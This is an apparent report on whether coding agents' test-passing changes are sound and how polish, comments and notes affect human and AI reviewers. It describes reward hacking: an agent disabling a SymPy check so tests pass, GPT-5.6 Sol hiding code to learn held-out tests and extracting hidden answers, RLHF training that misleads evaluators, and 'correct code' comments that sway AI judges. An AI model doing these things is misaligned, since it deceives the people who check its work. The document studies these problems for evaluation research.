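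GenProg had no description of what the program was for. Language models read the request, so the 2015 failure rates don't carry over to coding agents. But like GenProg, agents sometimes remove the code that raises an error instead of fixing the fault. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy is meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's fix turned it off in that mode, so SymPy accepted imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. The tests passed because none of them tried an imaginary point.

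The SymPy case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks from 12 Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen the tasks for clear descriptions and suitable tests. The benchmark applies an agent's patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen.

Wang, Pradel and Liu studied patches from three agents that had passed a benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix had changed, so the researchers ran the rest of each project's tests too, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the human fix. These tests revealed a difference in 29.6% of the patches.

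A differing patch can still be correct, since there can be several good ways to fix a bug. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all test-passing patches were wrong. The agents were early, and the count leaves out doubtful cases.

### What maintainers did with changes that passed

Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, look for more than correctness when they review a change. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one from pytest, a testing tool.

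The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 pull requests that had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed.

The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written it. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

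Reviewers are inconsistent, and a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores needed no correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

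On average, the corrected acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 57.6% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and 22.7% also satisfied a maintainer, or 33.4% after the correction. By that calculation, maintainers would reject about four in ten test-passing changes even after allowing for noise. METR puts the share at roughly half. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, puts it at half to two-thirds depending on the model, which matches the uncorrected figures.

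The correction assumes that maintainers reject good agent changes as often as good human ones. But they may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and approved them for that reason. If so, 68% is too high a baseline, and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

When maintainers rejected a change, they gave the main reason. Only some of the reasons point to a defect that the tests had missed:

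| Reason for rejection | What was wrong | Hidden defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change didn't resolve the issue or had bugs | Yes |
| Breaks other code | The change damaged another part of the project | Yes |
| Code quality | The code was verbose or ignored the project's standards | No |
| Other | The maintainer recorded no specific reason | Unknown |

Maintainers can reasonably reject code for its quality, because they will have to maintain it for years, even if it works as the test results suggest. The 24-point gap is therefore not a rate of hidden defects. It is even less a rate of shortcuts, because some hidden defects are ordinary mistakes.

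The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its test-passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to having poor code quality as their only problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. The news site The Decoder stresses that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

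METR's results also show that changes that passed the tests were much more likely to be acceptable to maintainers than changes that failed. Maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the changes that passed, before any correction for noise. They also reviewed 31 failed changes from 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of those tasks.

METR says the study does not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, for two reasons. The agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments from the reviewer and try again. Better prompts might also fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

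The models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study covers only three projects, and the corrected gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. METR found that maintainer acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are compared.

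### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject code that works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

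In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task description never mentioned. One task asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The human programmer happened to choose that name, but the task description doesn't mention it. An agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail the tests.

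In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one SymPy task, the human fix addressed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's figure does not necessarily contradict METR's finding of one wrongly rejected solution in 27 tasks, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid solution, in a group picked because a model kept failing them. METR counted rejected solutions that a maintainer would have accepted, and an agent can fail a badly tested task because its solution is actually wrong. METR's sample was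 also small and not random. If wrongful rejections are more common than in that sample, the test scores are too low and the gap between tests and maintainers is narrower than 24 points.

The audit also found that a model can write code that fits tests it can't see if it remembers the human solution. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model may have read that solution during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. Because the model recalled this detail, its pass is weak evidence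 of how it would handle new work.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, and later audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged suspicious tasks, followed by two parallel reviews. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken ones, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

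The tests were too strict in some of the broken tasks and too lax in others. Human reviewers named low test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. The AI-assisted review put this at 4.1%. Strict tests can therefore lower a benchmark score while lax tests raise it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

A failing test gives a reviewer reason to check both the code and the test, because the test itself may be wrong. This happened in the task where Claude Opus 4 had to compute integrals.

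### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

An agent can get hold of tests that benchmark designers have hidden from it. METR (2026) encountered this in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In its intermediate submissions for one task, it hid code that revealed information about the held-out tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

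The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors. Some of those results came from OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own report on the model acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

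METR has since expanded its measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new ones in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Models are still weaker on tasks where assessing success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

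Adding more tasks doesn't settle how to score a cheating attempt. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may understate its ability, while counting it as a success assumes it could have, which the attempt gives no evidence for. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed.

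## Why comments and tidy structure persuade human reviewers

Comments, names and layout don't affect how the program runs, so unlike a passing test, they give a reviewer no direct information about what `parse_duration` returns. Reviewers still draw conclusions from these features, and they have had some reason to do so when the author was human.

### Why polish is weaker evidence than it was

Polish here means clear names, a consistent layout and fluent comments. It takes a human programmer time, because once the code works they have to go back and rename things, split up long functions and write comments that match what the code does. Someone who spends an extra half hour on this has probably also spent time on the awkward cases. Polishing also tends to turn up mistakes, because it is hard to write a clear comment about a line you don't understand. Careless programmers could polish their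 code too, but usually don't bother.

A coding agent writes tidy code and fluent comments in the same pass as everything else, with almost no extra effort, whether or not it has solved the problem. In the invented change, the dictionary's single entry has a neat, accurate comment, which took the agent no more care to write than to leave out. If agents polish their faulty work about as often as their correct work, polish no longer helps a reviewer tell them apart, and the reviewer should give it less weight.

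The argument so far is only about how much polish is worth as evidence. To conclude that polish misleads reviewers, we must also assume that they still give it as much weight as they used to. Reviewers who have stopped trusting polish have lost a useful clue, but they haven't been misled.

### The argument in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose 80 of every 100 changes are sound, meaning they do what the developer asked, and 20 are not. Human authors polish 90% of their sound changes and 30% of their unsound ones, while agents polish 95% and 90%.

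| Of 100 changes | Human authors | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 72 | 76 |
| Polished and unsound | 6 | 18 |
| **Share of polished changes that are sound** | **92%** | **81%** |
| Unpolished and sound | 8 | 4 |
| Unpolished and unsound | 14 | 2 |
| **Share of unpolished changes that are sound** | **36%** | **67%** |

Before looking at a change, the reviewer should be 80% confident that it is sound. If a human wrote the change, polish should raise that confidence to 92% (72 ÷ 78). If an agent wrote it, the same polish should raise it only to 81% (76 ÷ 94), so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

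The difference comes from how much more often sound changes are polished than unsound ones. Human authors polish sound changes three times as often as unsound ones (90 ÷ 30), while agents polish them only slightly more often (95 ÷ 90). Agents' sound changes are polished slightly more often than humans', but this doesn't help the reviewer, because agents' unsound changes look nearly as good.

Untidiness is a good reason to look harder at a human's change, since only 36% of the untidy human changes are sound. It is a weaker warning among the agents' changes, and only six of those are untidy.

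A reviewer who sticks to the old rule will expect about 8 in every 100 polished changes to be unsound, but 19 will be. A reviewer who approves polished changes on sight will let through 18 of the agents' 20 unsound changes, compared with 6 of the humans' 20.

This result depends on how often agents polish their faulty work. If they did so 50% of the time instead of 90%, because struggling agents tend to leave messy code, polish would raise the reviewer's confidence to 88%. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many agent changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's standards, so agents don't always produce good-looking code.

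### Three objections

Tidy structure suggests that the author took care, but it also makes code easier to check, and that benefit is the same whoever wrote it. Suppose a careful reader finds half the faults in untidy code and three quarters of the faults in tidy code. Of 20 faulty changes, 10 would get past the reader if all were untidy, but only 5 if all were tidy. Tidiness helps this reader even if every change is tidy and it therefore can't be used to tell which ones are sound. However, only someone who reads the code gets this benefit. If the reader skims because the code looks tidy, and skimming finds a quarter of the faults, 15 will get through.

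Accurate comments help in a similar way, because they tell the reviewer what the author meant the code to do, and the reviewer can compare that with what it does. Earlier research, much of it from before AI assistants, gives this some support. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) cites one study in which people understood commented code faster and answered more questions about it correctly. It also cites an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which both good and bad comments made code seem more readable. The second result should worry reviewers, because they may take ease of reading as a sign that they have understood the code.

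Better models may also improve polish and correctness together. Suppose 95% of an agent's changes are sound, and it polishes them at the same rates as before. A polished change is then about 95% likely to be sound, compared with 92% for human authors. The reviewer would be right to trust this agent's polished code, but because of the agent's record, since the polish raises the probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The reviewer would need to know that record for the kind of task at hand, and couldn't learn it from a tidy diff.

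Despite these objections, polish still isn't a good way to tell whether an agent's change is sound. But the objections do show that a team would gain nothing by asking its agents for messier code.

### How well programmers judge AI-written checks

To test whether polish misleads people, an experiment has to show them incorrect work and record whether they accept it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, and report it in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error unless some condition holds. The study's assertions described what a function's result should look like, so they could serve as test oracles.

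The researchers took 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems for testing language models. For each function they had one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by a language model. Each participant saw ten functions, each with one assertion, and had to decide whether the assertion was right, assuming the function was correct.

One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion, slightly shortened here, was:

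```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result, and `l1` and `l2` are the two lists. If `l1` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `l2` is `[1, 4]`, the correct result is `[1]`. The assertion goes through `l1`, keeps both 1s, and compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`. These don't match, so the assertion raises an error even though the result is correct. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised it as correct.

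That was the most extreme case. Across all the functions, participants were right about 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly, with average confidence between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Participants accepted about half (49%) of the wrong assertions. Their approval was still informative, because they accepted correct assertions more often. If 80 of 100 assertions were correct, reviewers with these rates would approve about 59 correct ones and 10 wrong ones. An approval would raise confidence in an assertion from 80% to 85%.

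Participants who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the fault took 123. This may be because people stop checking early when an assertion looks plausible, or because finding a fault takes longer than overlooking one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the gap in accuracy may arise because people are inclined to accept what an AI has written, or because it is harder to find a flaw in a logical statement than to confirm a sound one. Every assertion in the study came from a language model, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have been more suspicious of a human author.

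### What the comments did

The same experiment comes closest to testing comments directly, because it included five versions of each assertion, right or wrong. One had no comment. The others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, required more than the assertion did, required less, or required more in some ways and less in others.

Comments did not make participants significantly more accurate, even when the comment matched the assertion exactly. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that comments would help. Comments in general also did not make participants significantly worse at spotting wrong assertions, which counts against the claim that any fluent comment gets faulty code accepted.

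Other comments included fewer requirements than the assertion. For the function above, one such comment described the result as sorted, with elements from both lists, but left out that the elements must not repeat. Everything in the comment is true, so a reader who checks it against the function will find no conflict.

| Comment | Accuracy | Average confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 3.99 |
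| Asked for less than the assertion | 54.3% | 4.25 |

The rise in confidence in this table is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the researchers describe the fall in accuracy as anecdotal. They did find a significant difference in accuracy between these incomplete comments and exact ones, with the odds of a correct judgement 42% lower for the incomplete comments (p = 0.037). They did not adjust for making several comparisons, so the accuracy finding could be due to chance, and the confidence finding looks firmer.

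The comment "Handle malformed input gracefully" in `parse_duration` has the same weakness. It is vague enough to be true, but it omits the one fact the reviewer needs, that the function returns 0 for malformed input.

The researchers found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of AI tools predicted participants' accuracy.

In a second study, ten programmers judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. They got 11 of the 50 judgements wrong. In 12 cases they relied at least partly on intuition, saying for example that an assertion sounded right, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. Participants did better when they could match each part of an assertion to a part of the function's description. For instance, one quickly saw that an assertion lacked a required check that all the inputs were integers. Structure that allows this kind of matching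 helps people find faults, which supports the first objection.

Judging an assertion is a narrower job than reviewing a pull request. The functions were a few lines long, and the comments came from GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The participants also had to assume the code was right, which a code reviewer can't do. The researchers expect people to do worse on larger programs but did not test this.

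### Adopting code and approving wrong code

Li and colleagues did find that comments influence programmers, but they measured how closely people's final code resembled ChatGPT's. They gave 173 people up to ten minutes to solve a JavaScript problem alone. Then they showed each person a solution by ChatGPT, with or without comments, and let them revise their own. In comparing the code, they counted both identical lines and similar structure and ignored the comments themselves.

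People who saw comments ended up with code closer to ChatGPT's. The coefficient was 0.336 (p = 0.027) on a score that combines four measures of similarity, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for age, gender and attitudes to AI. If the score is scaled in the usual way for such combinations, the effect is about a third of a standard deviation. Expertise made no significant difference, so experienced programmers were drawn to commented code as well.

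All the solutions in this experiment were correct, and the researchers had confirmed that they passed every test. A participant who copied more of the solution was therefore making a good decision, and the comments may simply have helped people see that the code was right. The result shows that comments make people more willing to use AI-written code, but the experiment didn't test whether comments make them more willing to use bad code. ChatGPT also wrote the two versions of each solution from different prompts, so the code may have differed in more than its comments.

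The largest of these experiments does measure error. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes. The set included a suggested revision, a small edit that answers a reviewer's comment and that others can accept with one click. The code was simple or complex, a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and the revision was right or wrong.

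Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, on the theory that people under mental strain rely on rules of thumb and take the suggestion at hand. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label.

This experiment varied the complexity of the code but not its polish. Its main result suggests that tidying should reduce wrong approvals if it makes a change simpler. But well-commented code can still be long and tangled, and an agent that writes more code than the task needs may make its mistakes harder to catch, even if it explains each line well.

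A smaller study suggests that more explanation doesn't always bring more agreement. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants real code changes along with AI reviews. Some reviews gave only a verdict, to accept or reject the change. Others added written feedback, and the fullest also explained the verdict with notes on particular lines of code.

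Participants trusted the fullest reviews most, rating them 3.99 out of 5, but they agreed with the AI most often, 89.22% of the time, when the feedback came without the extra notes. The researchers suggest that a fuller explanation gives people more to question. The study measured agreement with the AI, which is a mistake only when the AI is wrong, so lower agreement doesn't by itself mean that people reviewed the code better.

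The four experiments therefore support different parts of the argument:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Correctness of an assertion, kind of comment | Errors in judging it |
| Li and colleagues | Comments or no comments | Adoption of correct code |
| Singh and colleagues | Complexity, author label | Errors in accepting or rejecting a revision |
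| Gao and colleagues | Amount of explanation | Trust and agreement |

None of these studies gave reviewers the same faulty pull request in polished and unpolished forms, so the claim that polish as a whole gets faulty changes approved rests on indirect evidence.

### Earlier evidence on confidence and concealment

Before coding agents existed, researchers had already noticed that AI-written code could look better than it was. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. They randomly assigned 33 to have access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

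In one task, participants had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". A function that opens any file will seem to work when a programmer tries it on a few normal files, but an attacker could use it to read private files elsewhere on the machine.

In a study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks analysed. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The study doesn't show why. The assistant's code may have looked professional, or people may have assumed an AI would know more about security than they did. Most of the participants were undergraduates, the group without an assistant was small, and the model is now very old. Perry and colleagues also mention an earlier controlled study, limited to C, whose results on security were inconclusive.

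*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a later study, combined interviews with observed coding sessions in which 15 professional software engineers used AI assistants on tasks that involved security. It reports that the engineers' thinking about security moved from the time of writing to the time of review. If so, a reviewer who takes tidy code as a sign that its author has already considered security may be mistaken. The study was small and didn't count errors, so it can't show how often this change in habits leads to insecure code.

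Training can also make faults harder to see without making the code look tidier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they first watched how their evaluators worked. Because the evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward matched the evaluators' later judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

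Ten students who knew Python then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Programs that evaluators approved | up 14.3 percentage points |
| Programs that were actually correct | hardly any |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | from 31.3% to 45.7% |
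| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | up 18.3 percentage points |

The model's programs were less readable after training, so polish can't explain these results. Training made failures harder to notice without fixing them, because the programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Training a model on ratings from people who are impressed by comments or layout could have the same effect, but this experiment did not test that. It used a small model from 2023, ten evaluators and a reward that checked only two tests.

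### The camouflage hypothesis

Many practitioners believe that polish misleads reviewers. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and used language models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100. From these claims they built a theory of how coding agents affect review. The theory describes what practitioners say is happening, and the researchers present it as something for others to test.

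Practitioners describe two ways polish could cause harm. One is that clean, conventional code can "lower the reviewer's guard", as one source put it, so they read less closely and approve sooner. The other is camouflage, where a reviewer pays full attention but still misses the fault because the code around it looks right. In `parse_duration`, a reviewer who skims may never reach the line that returns 0, while one who reads every line may still accept it after seeing a comment about graceful handling and an ordinary-looking error block.

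The two explanations call for different remedies. If polish makes reviewers skim, a team could ask them to slow down or give them fewer changes to review. If it hides faults even from close readers, extra time won't help much, and reviewers need another method, such as running the code on an input the tests leave out. The shorter times for wrong acceptances in the assertion experiment fit the skimming explanation a little better, but the experiment didn't vary how polished the assertions were.

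Agarwal and colleagues also propose that scepticism can make up for the effect of polish. Practitioners say that people who distrust AI code read it more closely and catch more problems, though this takes them longer. These sources can't establish whether the proposal is right, because people who publish opinions about AI tools tend to be enthusiasts, critics or sellers of such tools, and AI may have written some of the posts.

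### Whether reviewers are as careful as they say

Reviewers report being sceptical. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes. More than three quarters of them had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

In all, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored change, while 27.6% require about the same and 11.3% require less. Their other answers point the same way:

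| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents also said they spend a smaller share of their time on the description of an AI-authored change and a larger share on running the code. These responses make sense given the signalling argument, because if an agent can produce a good description and a tidy diff with almost no effort, a reviewer should look for evidence that is harder to produce.

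Of the 158 people who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 40.5% mentioned code that doesn't fit the rest of the project or follow the rules of the business it serves.

The survey relies on what people say they do. It also presented human and AI authors side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast them, although they could always answer that they saw no difference. People who agree to answer a survey about reviewing AI code may also be more careful than average.

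In the experiment with 385 participants, an AI label had no statistically supported effect on what people accepted, which gives some reason to doubt the respondents. They may still be right, because a small edit in an experiment has no consequences, whereas a maintainer has to live with a merged change, and each participant saw only one kind of label. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, so the evidence on labels is mixed.

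Agarwal and colleagues found in GitHub records that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-authored pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-authored ones. By this measure, reviewers had become much more careful with agents' work, but no stricter than they were with other people's.

The measure covers only merged changes, so it misses the ones that strict reviewers blocked, and it counts a quick glance as a review. Projects merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even after allowing for their size. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts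 as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

Other evidence is also mixed on whether people review AI-written code more or less closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents' work. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people looked more closely or that the code needed more fixing.

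Company managers describe less caution than the practitioners in the survey. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use. Engineering leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's for its clean structure and consistent style, yet most said their teams often ship it without checking it line by line. New Relic also reports that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in use as peer-reviewed human code. New Relic sells its software to people who worry about such problems, and the comparison may be uneven. If much of the AI-generated code shipped unchecked, the missing review could account for some of the difference.

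## Whether AI reviewers are taken in by the same signals

A team that can't read every change closely can first have it read by an AI judge, a language model that grades or reviews code. The judge doesn't tire over a long queue, but the coding agent wrote much of what it reads, and an agent can describe faulty code as confidently as sound code.

### What a judge sees, and how researchers measure its errors

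The simplest AI judge reads a task description and a program, then answers "correct" or "incorrect" without running the code. Tools that review pull requests give the model more to read. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PR-Agent supplies the title, branch name and description along with the diff, while CodeRabbit supplies the title, description and commit messages. Other judges read a record of the agent's work, as the Qwen team's training monitor did. These judges can catch an agent looking up the official fix, which the diff wouldn't show.

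Researchers usually rely on tests to determine which programs are correct, then measure an AI judge's errors against those results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) counts each verdict as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", subtracts the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and averages the differences. A positive average means the judge is too lenient.

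An average of zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate. Suppose it approves 40 of 50 correct programs and 10 of 50 incorrect ones. The number it approves equals the number that are correct, so the average is zero, but 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. Separate approval rates for correct and incorrect programs are more informative.

### Six changes that leave a program's behaviour alone

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether changing only a program's appearance changes an AI judge's verdict. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed the original comments, then altered the programs in six ways. The last column gives the average change in the judges' accuracy, in percentage points and ignoring direction, across six models and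 all five languages.

| Alteration | What the researchers did | Usual effect on the judge | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | Added the comment "correct code" | More lenient | 16.2 |
| Misleading task comment | Added two or three false comments about what the code does | Stricter | 15.3 |
| Novice author | Added a comment saying a beginner wrote it | Stricter | 5.6 |
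| Renamed variables | Replaced names with 24 random letters | More lenient | 4.3 |
| Needless complexity | Added a function that the program never uses | No clear direction | 3.1 |
| Expert author | Added a comment saying an expert wrote it | Slightly more lenient in some models | 1.7 |

The comment "correct code" had the largest effect, even though it contains no evidence. The next table shows its average effect on each model, followed by the share of Python programs each model accepted without and with the comment.

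| Judge | Average change, five languages | Correct Python programs accepted | Wrong Python programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5 | 42.2% → 53.7% | 7.3% → 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.1 | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.5 | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.7 | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |
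| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 12.0% → 46.4% | 5.3% → 28.2% |

AI judges' tastes can differ from people's. Most people would find a variable called `zhVMfD` harder to follow than `total_sum`, but random names made the judges more lenient in 80% of cases. Enough padding also made wrong code more likely to be accepted. With eight unused functions added, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%.

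False comments about the task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs without them and only 59.8% with them. In one case that Moon and colleagues describe, the judge adopted the false description in its reasoning and rejected a correct program because of it. Those comments described something other than the assigned task. The experiment didn't test comments like those in `parse_duration`, which fit the developer's request and only leave out what the code fails to do.

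All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and short contest programs are much simpler than a pull request, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Notes about the code instead of changes to it

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judges' instructions but not the code. The judges saw two answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. The 5,352 pairs covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model that the researchers don't identify further.

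The researchers tested twelve biases. One was the order of the answers. Most of the others were notes describing the first answer favourably, for example as a refined revision or the work of a well-known model. For the two Qwen models, the researchers ran each pair in both orders. These are the results for writing code:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B: right answer first / second | Average | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: right answer first / second | Average |
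|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% / 75.4% | 71.5% | 61.0% / 44.3% | 52.6% |
| A refined revision | 76.7% / 65.5% | 71.1% | 86.9% / 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Confident in tone | 76.4% / 66.9% | 71.6% | 92.6% / 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Long and detailed | 57.6% / 80.2% | 68.9% | 30.4% / 72.1% | 51.2% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder picks the first answer almost every time, so its 92.6% accuracy when the right answer comes first doesn't show that it judges well.

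Some of the biases were consistent across all three tasks and all three judges. Notes about a confident tone or step-by-step reasoning made the judges more likely to choose the first answer, while a note about length made them less likely to choose it. Padding made judges more lenient in the earlier experiment, so a judge may react differently to long code than to a statement that an answer is long.

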